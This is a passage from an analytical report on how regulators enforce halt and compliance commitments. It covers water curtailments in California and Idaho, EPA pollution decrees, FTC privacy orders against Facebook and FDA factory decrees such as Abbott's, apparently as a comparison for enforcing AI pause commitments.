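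The Sixth District Court of Appeal ruled against the State Water Resources Control Board in September 2022, in a decision known as the *California Water Curtailment Cases*. The court held that the law on unauthorised diversions did not allow the Board to curtail pre-1914 rights merely because there was too little water for everyone. Pre-1914 holders who had stopped diverting in 2015 had therefore given up water under notices that this law did not authorise. The Board withdrew those notices eight years later, in November and December 2023, at the trial court's direction, according to its *Sacramento-San Joaquin Delta Watershed Drought & Curtailments 2021-2023*.

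The ruling limited the Board less than it might have, because the Board had already changed its method. In 2021 it adopted an emergency regulation and then issued curtailment orders under it, using a separate power that the court did not restrict. Right holders challenged that approach too. Valerie Kincaid, a lawyer who represents some of them, counted seven cases in five jurisdictions by the spring of 2022.

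The legislature closed part of the gap with Senate Bill 389, which the governor signed in October 2023. It lets the Board investigate an old right and demand evidence that it is valid. Another bill, AB 1337, would have let the Board curtail the oldest rights without a drought emergency, but it did not pass. In 2025 the legislature extended the emergency rules for the Scott and Shasta until 2031, or until permanent flow requirements replace them. In the rest of the state, the Board's surest way to curtail the oldest rights still depends on an emergency.

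### The complaint against Scott Valley Irrigation District

The first cases under the higher fines came in 2026. In July the State Water Board filed a complaint against the Scott Valley Irrigation District, the largest diverter on the Scott River. The district had returned certification forms in 2021 and 2024, which the Board takes as evidence that it knew it had to watch for curtailment updates. Its meter posted its diversions online, so Board staff could see whether the district had stopped diverting.

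A curtailment order from July 2024 was still in force, and the Board suspended or reinstated it as the river rose and fell. On 21 May 2026 the flow dropped below the 150 cfs minimum, and the Board told every surface-water user to stop diverting immediately. The district's meter showed diversions continuing until 27 May, the day the Board sent a notice of violation. The district's president, Jim Morris, later wrote that it had kept the water on to give livestock owners time to find other sources.

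Rain then raised the river, and the Board let the district divert again on condition that it stop when the flow fell to 175 cfs. The flow fell below that level early on 31 May. The next day, with the river at 156 cfs and the district still diverting, Morris told staff he had not known he had to stop. That evening he denied that the Board could curtail anyone while the river was above its minimum, by then 125 cfs, and said the district would keep diverting until the river fell to that level. The river reached 125 cfs at about 12:30 p.m. on 3 June. An hour later Morris reported that crews were on their way to shut off the diversion, and by 4 p.m. the meter showed that it had stopped.

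According to the Board, the district obeyed the trigger it had accepted but ignored the higher one, which it disputed. The higher trigger was meant to keep water for people with older rights. The Board believes that because the district kept pumping after the river fell below it, the river probably reached the minimum sooner, and then everyone had to stop.

The complaint alleges ten days of violation and 317 acre-feet of water. The maximum penalty would be $1,051,000, but the Board's prosecutors proposed $300,000. They accepted that the immediate harm to the river seemed minor, since the district took three-quarters of the water while the flow was above the minimum. They also credited the district for helping refill the valley's groundwater. These remain allegations, and the district had 20 days to request a hearing, at which the Board could raise or lower the fine. The proposed fine works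 out to about $946 per acre-foot, over a hundred times what the Shasta association paid.

The complaint came sixty days after the first alleged day of violation. That is quick compared with the years Ekdahl described, probably partly because the meter meant staff did not have to estimate the volume. But the fine was still only a proposal seven weeks after the diversion had ended. The district had also received three earlier notices of violation, one in 2023 and two in 2024, which did not prevent a fourth.

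To address this delay, the Board's staff recommended after the 1976–77 drought that the Board be able to order an illegal diverter to stop while the hearing was under way. AB 460 originally included a similar power, which its author gave up to win over opponents.

### Idaho's three-week order

Idaho's largest recent curtailment order ended in an agreement. On 30 May 2024, the state's Department of Water Resources ordered the holders of about 6,400 groundwater rights on the Eastern Snake Plain to stop pumping. The order applied to rights newer than 31 March 1954 and covered up to 500,000 acres of farmland. Wells there draw down an aquifer that feeds the Snake River, and the department had forecast that canal users with older rights would be short 74,100 acre-feet of water that season.

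Groundwater users could avoid the halt if they belonged to a district that was following an approved plan to make up the canal users' losses, but the department had found six districts out of compliance. On 20 June, three weeks after the order, the groundwater districts and the canal users reached a settlement for the season that let the farmers it covered keep irrigating. They also agreed to negotiate a longer-term plan, which they concluded that November.

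The 500,000 acres are the land that the order threatened, not land that went dry. Some farmers may have shut off their wells in those three weeks, but the order's main effect was to force a settlement. The settlement still benefited the canal users, who wanted water, because the groundwater districts could supply or save some without stopping pumping altogether. A halt meant to prevent a danger is harder to trade for a settlement, unless the operator can offer something else that removes the danger.

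## Consent decrees with polluters and with Facebook

A company under a consent decree has signed the terms, whereas irrigators who break a curtailment order can say they never agreed to it. Decrees are therefore a closer test of whether companies keep expensive promises. Most pollution decrees let a plant keep running while its owner installs better equipment, although some factory decrees let a regulator stop production. The pollution cases still show how often anyone checks a court-backed promise and what happens when a company breaks one.

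### How a decree works after signing

Erie Coke's plant in Pennsylvania made coke, a fuel for foundries and steelworks. In September 2016 the company settled a federal lawsuit over its emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The *Consent Decree* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania, 2016) mostly covers leaking valves and waste streams, but its rules on breaches are typical of US pollution settlements.

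The company had to pay a $500,000 penalty within 30 days. Within 90 days, it had to propose at least three independent contractors. It would then pick its auditor from those the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved. It had to report on its progress every six months for two years, then annually. If it broke the decree, it had 15 days to tell the government, or 24 hours if the breach might immediately endanger people or the environment. The plant manager or a company officer had to certify each report and could go to prison for knowingly lying in one. Government inspectors could enter whenever the plant was operating, but the routine information came from the company.

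The decree fixed stipulated penalties for each kind of breach. Breaking the rules on benzene waste cost $500 a day for the first 14 days, $1,000 a day up to day 30 and $1,500 a day after that. One breach lasting a year would therefore cost

14 × $500 + 16 × $1,000 + 335 × $1,500 = $525,500

The company owed these penalties only if the government demanded them in writing. The government could also reduce or waive them "in the unreviewable exercise of its discretion", so no court could overrule that decision. The plant's neighbours had no right to enforce the decree.

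If Erie Coke disputed a demand, negotiations could take almost four months before the company had to go to the judge. Penalties kept accumulating during that time, and if the company lost, it owed them all with interest. Disputing a demand therefore did not give the company the cheap delay that the Shasta ranchers had.

A company that finds its decree too expensive can ask for a modification. If the government agrees, the judge must still approve any important change. If the government refuses, the company must persuade the judge, usually by showing that the facts or the law have changed significantly. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a party ordinarily cannot rely on events it actually anticipated when it signed. A company that expected to lose customers by keeping its promise would therefore struggle to justify a modification by citing those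 losses. Erie Coke's decree also ruled out lack of money as an excuse for delay.

If an operator refuses to comply, the government can ask the judge to hold it in contempt of court, which requires strong proof that it disobeyed a clear order. The judge can then fine the operator for each further day of disobedience, at a rate high enough to make it obey, and can jail the individuals responsible. These fines can exceed the penalty rates set in the decree. But a judge will normally act only after someone has noticed the breach and asked the court to enforce the decree.

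### Erie Coke from its first decree to its closure

The 2016 decree was Erie Coke's second. In 2010 Pennsylvania had denied the plant an operating permit and ordered it to shut down, according to local campaigners quoted by GASP, a clean-air group in Pittsburgh. The company avoided closure by signing a decree with the state. According to the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection's *Erie Coke Pays $6 Million Penalty; Agrees to Upgrade Coke Ovens*, the company and its chief executive paid $6 million and promised to bring the plant into compliance. The department's secretary said the settlement "confirms that no one is above the law".

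The federal decree that followed required Erie Coke to comply with all its Clean Air Act permits as well as the benzene rules. Prosecutors later charged the company with crimes running from October 2015 to December 2019, which covers the entire time the decree was in force before the plant closed (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Pennsylvania, *Erie Coke and Corporate Officer Indicted for Violating the Clean Air Act*). The company pleaded guilty in 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, it had opened caps above its ovens, letting gases escape directly into the air and bypass the plant's monitors. It then knowingly sent regulators false emissions data every quarter. The releases violated the company's permit and therefore the decree. A decree that relies on self-reports gives little protection against a company willing to falsify them.

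State officials noticed more violations from June 2017, about nine months after the federal government filed its decree. In February 2019 they ordered the company to investigate the cause, and on 1 July they refused to renew its permit and asked a county court to close the plant, according to Erie News Now's *Erie Coke Denied Operating Permit; DEP Files for Injunction to Close Plant*. WHYY's *Pennsylvania environmental regulators move to shut down Erie Coke plant* quoted the state's environment secretary as saying the company had offered no "viable plans to assure future compliance". The company, which employed 125 people, called the decision "a shock" and appealed. It kept the ovens running during the appeal, according to WHYY's *Erie coke plant to keep operating pending ruling on appeal*.

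Erie News Now's *Workers Turned Away, Told Erie Coke is Closing Down* reported that the city then told Erie Coke it could no longer send wastewater into the municipal sewers. On 19 December 2019 the company turned its employees away at the gate. It confirmed the shutdown a few hours later, according to Warren's *Erie Coke Shuts Down* (2019). The hearing on its permit was still two months off, according to GASP's *Erie Coke Corp. Shutting Down Operations* (2019). The mayor told the Associated Press (2019) that closing was "the company's decision" and that the city had only wanted it to obey the wastewater rules.

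Erie Coke closed its plant before any judge ordered it to. The state had refused the plant a permit, which put its future in doubt, but the company could keep operating while it appealed. Losing sewer service probably decided the timing, because the plant ran around the clock and the permit appeal did not restore the service. As on the Klamath, an authority that could withhold something got results faster than one that had to win a case. Neither decree made the plant comply for long, though the 2010 settlement may have kept it open for another nine years.

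In October 2025, almost six years after the closure, the judge in the criminal case fined the company $700,000. The Justice Department said the amount partly reflected how little money the company had left. The judge and the prosecutor both said they wished they could have done more, according to the USA Today Network's *Erie Coke fined $700,000 in sentence that ends environmental case, divides courtroom* (2025).

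### How closely the EPA watches

Erie Coke hid its emissions, but the EPA has also failed to follow up on possible breaches that a company itself reported. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Reduce Risk of Undetected Clean Air Act Violations* (2015) examined three decrees, one each with the cement maker Lafarge, the utility American Electric Power and the chemical company Rhodia. The auditors picked two plants under each decree, read the agency's files on them and interviewed staff, but did not visit the plants.

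All six files had gaps. Those on Rhodia's two plants lacked twice-yearly compliance reports, and the regional office at times had nobody assigned to Rhodia's decree. The agency had a manual on monitoring decrees, but its enforcement managers could not give the auditors a complete copy, and only one of the seven regional offices in the review used the manual.

In 2010 and 2011, Rhodia's plant in Baton Rouge reported three possible breaches of its limit on sulfuric acid mist. The auditors estimated that in two of these incidents the plant had emitted between 50 and 768 times the limit. Together with other suspected breaches at Rhodia's two plants, these could have led to $226,100 in stipulated penalties. The auditors found no record that the EPA had reviewed the incidents, demanded the money or decided to waive it. EPA managers replied that they could still collect it at any time before the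 decree ended.

Cynthia Giles, then the EPA's head of enforcement, objected that three decrees could not show a national problem. Her staff focused on the main milestones, such as paying the penalty and completing the required work. In fiscal 2014, she wrote, they had for the first time met their target of tracking overall compliance for every decree. Closer monitoring would also take staff away from new cases.

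Giles was right that the sample was small and not random, and the auditors did not measure how many companies obey their decrees. But they found that the EPA often lacked the documents to tell whether these six plants were obeying, years after the companies had signed. For a company considering a breach, such missing documents lower p, the chance of having to pay, even if it reports the breach itself.

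### What violations earned and what decrees changed

Even after paying a penalty, a company may still profit from breaking the law. Atkinson's *Profiting from Pollution* tested this on 845 federal court cases against factories, power plants and other fixed sources that had violated the Clean Air Act. EPA policy is that a penalty should at least remove any significant gain from the violation. Most of that gain comes from delay, because a company that buys a filter ten years late can invest the money in the meantime.

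To estimate the gain, Atkinson rebuilt the calculation that the EPA uses when it sets penalties. With a constant rate of return, it reduces to

gain = C × [(P₀ ÷ P₁) × (1 + r)ᵗ − 1]

C is the cost of compliance when the company pays for it. P₀ and P₁ are construction prices at the start and end of the delay, r is the yearly return the company could earn, and t is the delay in years. The gain from delay grows with the return and shrinks if construction prices rise while the company waits.

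Atkinson's main example is ASARCO's copper smelter in Hayden, Arizona, which had been breaking a rule on toxic emissions since 2005. Under a 2015 decree, the company agreed to about $150 million of improvements, a $4.5 million penalty and $9 million of local projects, such as paving a road. Atkinson counted only the delay from 2011 to 2015. The improvements would have cost $142.7 million in 2011, but by waiting, ASARCO needed to set aside only $118.3 million that year to have $150 million in 2015. He calculated that this $24.4 million difference had grown to $32.6 million by 2015, though the figures he prints for the earlier steps give closer to $31 million. After subtracting the penalty and the local projects, he estimated that ASARCO gained about $19.1 million from the delay. The EPA could have sought up to $138.9 million in penalties.

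Across all 845 cases, companies gained an estimated $4.15 billion and paid $961 million in penalties and related projects. They gained more than they paid in 36 per cent of cases, mostly the big ones. In the quarter of cases with the highest compliance costs, the median gain was 6.3 times the penalty. The true gains were probably larger, because Atkinson lacked the violations' start and end dates and used a shorter period instead.

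But these penalties punished the conduct that led to the decrees. Atkinson did not study whether companies obeyed the decrees afterwards. ASARCO, which had profited from waiting, apparently did obey its decree. Its improvements cost $229 million, about 50% more than estimated, and it finished them in August 2019, a few months before the deadline.

Decrees also seem to have cut pollution on a large scale. EPA officials estimated that the settlements in Atkinson's data would reduce sulfur dioxide emissions by about 3 million tons a year, roughly a fifth of national emissions in 2005. They made these forecasts when they settled, assuming the companies would comply.

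The forecasts help explain why the EPA accepts small penalties. A company facing a large penalty is more likely to fight in court, and its plant may keep polluting in the meantime. Atkinson puts the social cost of the extra emissions in an average profitable case at between $67 million and $346 million a year. The agency could therefore reasonably give up several million dollars in penalties to get the equipment running a year sooner. But other companies then learn that they can save money by waiting until the government sues.

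The evidence is less clear on how plants respond to enforcement in general. In *Effectiveness of Government Interventions at Inducing Better Environmental Performance*, Glicksman and Earnhart (2008) asked whether some kinds of plant respond more than others. They followed 499 large US chemical plants from 1995 to 2001, compared what each plant discharged into rivers and other waters with what its permit allowed, and related this to inspections and sanctions at that plant and at similar ones. They found little consistent pattern. For example, they expected larger plants to respond more strongly, but only one of eight tests supported this.

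Regulators sometimes modify a permit after a breach instead of punishing it, and how managers respond also matters for decrees. They might feel that they owe the regulator better behaviour in return, or conclude that every rule is negotiable. In the study, plants with modified permits responded more strongly to the threat of federal inspections and sanctions, but less strongly to state inspections of their own sites. This somewhat supports the first possibility, though the data did not show whether a modification had made the permit easier to meet. The study grouped court-ordered improvements with fines, so it has no separate result for decrees.

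### Facebook's orders of 2012 and 2020

In July 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued an order that barred Facebook from misleading users about their privacy and required regular outside assessments for 20 years. Facebook agreed to the order, which was administrative rather than a court decree because the FTC issued it without going to court. The order mattered because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but can seek penalties for breaking an order.

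The FTC began investigating in 2018, after reports that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In July 2019 the agency alleged that Facebook had broken the 2012 order by misleading users about their control over their data. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept stricter rules.

The penalty equalled 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue of $55.8 billion and nearly a quarter of that year's profit, a far heavier burden than the Shasta ranchers' $50 each. Yet when news of the deal leaked on 12 July, Facebook's shares rose 1.8 per cent, adding roughly $10 billion to its market value. Investors had known since April that a large penalty was likely, because the company had set aside $3 billion for it. The rise therefore suggests that investors were relieved the terms were no worse and did not expect the new rules to do much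 damage to the business.

The stricter order took effect in April 2020. Three years later the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had broken it. Among other things, it said the company had misled parents about whom their children could contact through its Messenger Kids app. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18. It also proposed a conditional halt, under which Meta would have to stop releasing new or modified products until an independent assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order. Someone outside the company would then have decided when releases could resume, and the delays might have cost Meta more than another fine.

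The FTC wanted to impose these terms without Meta's consent. Its *Commission Order to Show Cause* relies on a law that lets the agency change its own orders if circumstances have changed or the public interest requires it. Even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to begin the process, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*.

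Meta denied the allegations, and its lawyer told the commissioners at a hearing that the agency could not reopen the settlement in this way (FTC, 2024). The commissioners rejected this argument in January 2025, in the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*. Meta had also gone to court, where a federal judge at first refused to stop the agency, according to The Record's *Meta loses court bid seeking to stop FTC from reopening privacy order*. A lower court dismissed Meta's challenge, but an appeals court later revived it, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026).

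The dispute was still unresolved in April 2026, when the FTC was opposing Meta's latest motion (Yuan and Swift, 2026, *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening*). The halt on new products had not taken effect almost three years after the agency proposed it. That August, in the second week of a trial, Meta agreed to settle a separate case with four dozen states that accused it of harming minors (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

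The 2012 order made Facebook's $5 billion penalty possible, which is a strong argument for such orders. But if the FTC's latest allegations are true, even that penalty did not secure full compliance. The FTC claims the power to tighten its orders, and the same law also lets it loosen or cancel them. A court decree is harder to tighten than an FTC order, but also harder for new officials to abandon.

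### EPA enforcement since 2025

The government decides how strictly to enforce a decree. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Declining Environmental Enforcement in Trump's Second Term* (2026) counts the civil lawsuits the Justice Department filed for the EPA in the first year of four presidential terms, and the decrees courts entered. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement, but it drew the counts from federal court records.

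| First year of | Lawsuits filed | Decrees entered |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's second term (2013) | 127 | 186 |
| Trump's first term (2017) | 86 | 115 |
| Biden's term (2021) | 67 | 112 |
| Trump's second term (2025) | 16 | 40 |

Earlier administrations had begun 33 of the 40 cases that ended in decrees in 2025.

The EPA (2026) described its results for the fiscal year to September 2025 as strong, reporting that it had concluded 2,127 civil cases, the most in nine years. Both sets of figures can be right, because the EPA settles most cases without going to court. The Environmental Integrity Project also found that these administrative settlements had risen by 35 per cent compared with the same months under Biden. But they usually deal with simpler violations and do not produce consent decrees.

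The EPA's annual report left out the number of court cases, according to *EPA's Enforcement Report Press Release*, a critical commentary by EDGI, a group that tracks federal environmental data. Giles, who had defended the agency against its inspector general in 2015, now criticized it. She attributed 99 per cent of the year's court-imposed civil penalties to the Biden administration's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden*.

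According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*, the number of court cases concluded in 2009, Obama's first year, was among the highest since 2005, so the time a new president's officials need to prepare cases may not explain a slow first year. None of these counts measures how closely the EPA watches companies already under decrees, so they are only indirect evidence about enforcement of existing promises.

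Two EPA memos described by the Environmental Integrity Project affect future consent decrees. Under one, enforcement staff have needed a political appointee's approval since December 2025 to include most requirements for monitoring or outside audits in a settlement. Without those requirements, a decree depends even more on the company's own reports, the weakness that Erie Coke exploited. The other, from March 2025, requires similar approval for any enforcement action that would shut down an energy-producing facility, though the EPA can still seek such a halt.

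The government may also try to release companies from decrees they have signed. The Justice Department has declared that an executive order can "displace" requirements in a 2020 decree, according to *Zeldin Wants You to Think His EPA Is Serious About Environmental Enforcement*, a critique by the environmental law group Earthjustice. If judges accept that argument, a president could free a company from its promise without the company having to show that anything else had changed.

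## Factory decrees that let a US regulator stop production

Erie Coke could keep its ovens running under its decree while it made repairs. Under most US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decrees, by contrast, the company must stop some or all production until the agency agrees that it can restart, and the agency can later stop production again by sending a letter. These decrees are the closest legal parallel to an AI pause commitment because the company agrees to the halt.

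Under the usual terms described in *Deconstructing the Consent Decree* (Weinman, Oyster and Band, 2020), an independent expert hired by the company must first find that the factory complies with the law. The FDA then reviews the expert's reports and makes its own inspection. Every decree lets the FDA stop production again by letter, without a judge's approval. The FDA's policy is to name responsible executives as defendants alongside the company, so the order binds them personally.

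### The stop clause in Abbott's decree

Abbott Laboratories makes baby formula in Sturgis, Michigan. In May 2022, after inspectors found dangerous bacteria in its plant there, the company signed a decree that has all five parts of a complete halt commitment. The Justice Department's *Consent Decree of Permanent Injunction* (2022) provides for a halt in two situations.

A failed test is one trigger for a halt. Under its decree, Abbott must test its powdered infant formula for Salmonella and for Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill young babies. If it finds either in the formula, finished or still in production, it must stop production as soon as practicable, and no later than the end of the current batch. No one has to decide first whether the contamination is serious enough to justify stopping. Abbott must also send the result to the FDA within 24 hours.

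The FDA can also order Abbott to stop making powdered products if it concludes, from an inspection or any other information, that the company has broken the decree or food safety law. Abbott normally has ten business days to comply or object in writing. If Abbott objects and the FDA confirms the order, Abbott must obey immediately. If the FDA states that the matter raises a significant public health concern, Abbott must obey as soon as it receives the order.

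Abbott can challenge an order in court, but it has to stay shut in the meantime unless the judge suspends the order. Going to court therefore does not delay a shutdown the way Erie Coke's permit appeal did. The judge considers only the written record the FDA had, and defers to the agency unless its decision was arbitrary or unlawful.

FDA inspectors can enter without notice, take samples and copy records, and Abbott pays for their time. An independent auditor also visits, at first every six months and later once a year, and reports to the FDA and Abbott at the same time. After either kind of halt, Abbott needs the FDA's written permission to restart. The agency has 15 or 20 business days to answer a request and can extend the deadline by the same amount, but Abbott can never treat silence as permission.

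The fine is the weakest part of the decree, and a much smaller threat than the FDA's power to close the plant. Abbott owes $30,000 for each business day of violation, up to $5 million a year. A continuous violation would reach that cap after 167 business days, or about eight months, and add nothing to that year's fine afterwards.

### How the Sturgis plant came to close

The FDA had warnings about Sturgis long before it acted. It took more than 15 months to address a whistleblower's complaint from February 2021, according to the HHS inspector general's audit, *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved*. In September 2021 the agency learned of a baby with a Cronobacter infection who had reportedly consumed formula from the plant. By 17 February 2022 it knew of four such babies. All had been hospitalized, and the infection may have contributed to two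 deaths.

FDA commissioner Califf (2022) told the Senate in *Infant Formula Crisis* that his staff had planned an inspection for early January. They postponed it after Abbott reported about a dozen Covid cases among its workers, and arrived on 31 January.

Five swabs from surfaces in the plant tested positive for the dangerous species of Cronobacter. Inspectors took one of them from the cover of a hopper that feeds scoops into formula containers, while workers were packaging a batch. The dryers that turn liquid formula into powder had cracks where bacteria could survive. The Justice Department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2022) also cites company records of 310 leaks and other water problems over 25 months in areas meant to stay dry. Abbott had found Cronobacter in two batches of finished formula, in 2019 and 2020, and destroyed both.

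The case for closing the plant was based on the plant's condition. None of the strains found there matched the two samples available from sick babies, and the FDA never established that the formula had made any of them ill.

Abbott stopped production on 15 February and began a recall two days later. Both steps were formally voluntary, though the FDA had told the company that a recall was needed. The agency could have ordered one, but the HHS inspector general found that it lacked adequate procedures for doing so. The inspector general recommended that the FDA write such procedures, and in 2026 still listed that recommendation as unimplemented.

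The inspection results also show a gap in the decree that followed. In February 2022, the FDA found Cronobacter on surfaces but none in the formula it sampled. Under the decree, bacteria on a surface lead to more cleaning and testing, and only bacteria in the formula automatically stop production. The FDA's results would therefore not have triggered a halt, although the contaminated batches of 2019 and 2020 would have. As Califf noted, tests of finished formula are unlikely to detect low levels of contamination. This makes the FDA's power to order a halt on other evidence essential, but the agency must be willing to use it.

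### The shortage and the restart

Keeping the Sturgis plant shut also put babies at risk. It had produced about a fifth of the country's formula, according to ProPublica. It was also the only plant where Abbott made certain formulas for babies with rare metabolic disorders, some of whom could not safely switch to another product. Before the shutdown, shops had roughly 90 per cent of powdered formula products in stock. By early July this had fallen to nearly 70 per cent, according to NPR Illinois (2022). In one survey of mainly low-income families, nearly half the parents said they had resorted to an unsafe feeding practice, such as watering down formula.

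Califf later said of the decision to stop production that "we had no choice given the insanitary conditions", according to CBS News. But the shortage influenced what the FDA did next. It exempted the metabolic formulas made at the same plant from the recall and let Abbott release existing stock case by case after an outside review. The FDA judged that the benefit could outweigh the risk of infection for a baby with no alternative.

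The agency also chose to negotiate with Abbott instead of asking a judge to impose terms that the company opposed. Califf told the senators that Abbott's market share was part of the reason. He thought a negotiated decree would give the FDA more control over the outcome and make a safe restart more likely. He conceded that negotiating left the government without full control over the timing. The two sides filed the decree on 16 May, three months after production had stopped. In announcing it, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Michigan (2022) said the government's actions would help to "safely increase the supply of baby formula".

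The restart terms were easier for specialty formulas, the products that babies needed most. To make them again, Abbott had to clean, dry and test the equipment with its expert and send the FDA the expert's report. For ordinary formula, the expert also had to inspect the whole plant and certify that Abbott had corrected every deficiency, and the FDA had to give written approval to the company's plans for sanitation, testing and training.

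Abbott restarted the plant on 4 June, 109 days after it had stopped. Nine days later a storm flooded part of the site. Production resumed on 1 July with EleCare, a specialty formula, according to the company's updates (Abbott, 2022). Around 10 July, nearly five months after the shutdown, Abbott was still not making Similac, its leading brand, there. The FDA had made exceptions for babies who had no good alternative, but the halt on ordinary formula lasted well into the shortage.

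### Sturgis under the decree

Seven months after Abbott signed the decree, FDA inspectors found problems similar to those that had closed the plant. ProPublica reports that, in an inspection that ended in December 2022, they recorded six occasions when workers had cleaned up a leak without taking the required swabs for bacteria. They also saw what looked like insects near the equipment. The FDA issued a citation, which records what inspectors saw and is not a final ruling. If the inspectors were right, Abbott had broken the decree, which requires it to obey the food safety rules they cited.

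ProPublica's account mentions no fine or order to stop. If the FDA had treated each missed set of swabs as one day of violation, Abbott would have owed $180,000. Patrick Stone, a former FDA inspector and now a consultant, thought the agency should have been much tougher. Abbott said it had dealt with all the observations and that inspectors had raised no major issues since.

In April 2025 current and former workers at Abbott's Sturgis plant told ProPublica that leaks still went unrepaired, that colleagues skipped swabs and that managers were pushing for more output. Abbott denied cutting corners and said the plant had made 41 per cent less formula in 2024 than in 2021. The head of the firm that audits the plant said he had raised concerns about workers not following procedures in earlier audits, but not in the latest one. According to Abbott's *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading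 ProPublica Story* (2025), a 19-day FDA inspection that covered the workers' allegations ended that month without any written observations. That is good evidence about the plant's condition during those weeks, but it does not show whether workers had skipped swabs earlier.

The conduct that led to the decree eventually cost Abbott far more than the decree's fines could. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in 2023. Lynch (2026) reports in *Baby formula maker Abbott Labs to pay nearly $385 million* that prosecutors wanted to bring felony charges but senior officials would not let them. Henderson (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Stopped Criminal Charges Against Abbott Nutrition for Infant Formula Illnesses* that a department spokesperson said criminal charges would have been "heavy-handed".

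In September 2026 Abbott agreed, without admitting fault, to pay nearly $385 million to settle civil claims that it had knowingly made formula in insanitary conditions and sold it through government programmes. That is about 77 times the decree's maximum annual fine. Three whistleblowers who had sued on the government's behalf will receive $69 million of the settlement (Briscoe, 2026, *Sturgis baby formula factory agrees to pay $385 million settlement*). Rewards this large give employees a strong reason to report what inspectors miss, which makes a company more likely to have to pay.

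### Genzyme's decree and the share of revenue

The biotechnology company Genzyme made drugs for rare genetic diseases at its Allston plant in Boston. In June 2009, a virus contaminated the plant and forced it to close temporarily. The closure caused shortages of Cerezyme, which treats Gaucher disease, and Fabrazyme, which treats Fabry disease, according to CHEManager's *Genzyme Says Terms of Plant Decree Finalized* (2010).

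The decree that Genzyme and the FDA finalised in May 2010 did not stop production at the plant. Genzyme could continue shipping both drugs, according to the company's announcement (Bionity's *Genzyme Announces Final Terms of FDA Consent Decree* (2010)). It could also supply a third drug, Thyrogen, with a letter to doctors describing the patients for whom the FDA considered it medically necessary, according to Pharmaceutical Business Review's *Genzyme Finalises Allston Manufacturing Plant Consent Decree*.

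In return, Genzyme gave up $175 million upfront, which the FDA described as "unlawful profits" from products made at the plant, according to Drug Discovery and Development's *Genzyme Hit With $175M Federal Penalty* (2010).

The decree also set deadlines and penalties for missing them. Genzyme had to move the filling and finishing of its drugs, the last steps in production, out of Allston by 28 November 2010 for drugs sold in the United States and by 31 August 2011 for the rest. If it was late, the FDA could take 18.5 per cent of Genzyme's revenue from anything filled or finished there after the deadline, according to BioCentury's *Genzyme, FDA finalize Consent Decree* (2010). Genzyme also had to overhaul the plant, which it expected to take two to three years. The FDA could charge $15,000 a day for each affected drug if Genzyme missed milestones in that work, PharmTech reported. These reports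 all predate the first deadline, so they do not show whether Genzyme met its milestones.

The two penalties covered different duties, but applying both to the same year-long delay shows how differently they work. The flat fine comes to

$15,000 × 365 = $5.475 million

for each drug, however well it sells. The revenue penalty equals the flat fine when a drug's yearly sales are $5.475 million ÷ 0.185, or about $29.6 million. The sales figures below are invented.

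| Yearly sales of the drug | Flat daily fine | 18.5 per cent of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $5.5 million | $1.9 million |
| $29.6 million | $5.5 million | $5.5 million |
| $400 million | $5.5 million | $74 million |

For the best-selling drug, the revenue penalty is more than 13 times the flat fine. It also rises automatically if sales grow after the company signs, so nobody has to predict years ahead what stopping will cost. California's charge for each acre-foot of water works similarly.

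But a revenue penalty can be too small to make a company stop. Suppose the drug with $400 million in sales has a profit margin of 50 per cent, or $200 million. If the company keeps selling the drug and pays the $74 million penalty, it still keeps $126 million. A company that is certain to pay the penalty and has nothing else to lose is better off stopping only if its profit margin is below 18.5 per cent. This threshold is the same at any level of sales, because the penalty and the profit are both percentages of sales.

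Genzyme's penalty therefore worked more like a charge for continuing production than a halt. This may have been deliberate, because a strict ban would have cut off patients who had already been through one shortage if the new filling site had not been ready in time. The penalty gave the company a reason to hurry while allowing it to keep supplying the drugs.

### How often the FDA uses its power

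Weinman and colleagues counted 93 cases between January 2013 and mid-November 2020 in which the government sought a court order under food and drug law. It obtained a consent decree or another permanent order in 86. But the researchers knew of fewer than ten publicised occasions in two decades when the FDA had used a decree to order a shutdown, a recall or another corrective step.

That could mean that companies usually obey, that the FDA is reluctant to use the power, or that most orders never become public. Weinman and colleagues give no compliance rate, and the inspector general's audit examined how the FDA handled complaints, inspections and recalls, not whether companies followed their decrees. After the December 2022 inspection at Sturgis, the FDA knew of apparent violations but seems to have issued only a citation, which is some evidence of reluctance.

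A strict halt can also put a company out of business. Cantrell Drug Company, which prepared custom medicines, signed a decree in 2018 that barred it from making them until it fixed its problems. It met the FDA's conditions for restarting in five months, but by then it had declared bankruptcy, and it closed soon afterwards. Cases like this give other companies more reason to fight a decree or to hide the problems that might lead to one.

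### When customers depend on the factory

Genzyme and Abbott were in a stronger position than most companies because patients and parents could not easily replace their products. The FDA let Genzyme keep shipping, and it gave Abbott exemptions and a negotiated decree. These choices were defensible, since a baby who can tolerate only one formula needs it even if the factory is dirty. But they also mean that a company with few competitors has less to fear from a stop clause. In the p × F + L test, such a company's gain from continuing (G) is large because its customers have few alternatives, and p is low because the regulator knows this.

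Having an alternative source ready would ease the problem. Califf complained that Abbott had no plan for making its metabolic formulas anywhere else. The government had to fly in formula from abroad, and Abbott increased imports from its plant in Ireland. If a second factory could have made the specialty products, the FDA could have kept all of Sturgis shut with much less danger to the babies who relied on them. A decree could require such a backup before any halt is needed, much as Genzyme's required the company to move its filling work elsewhere.

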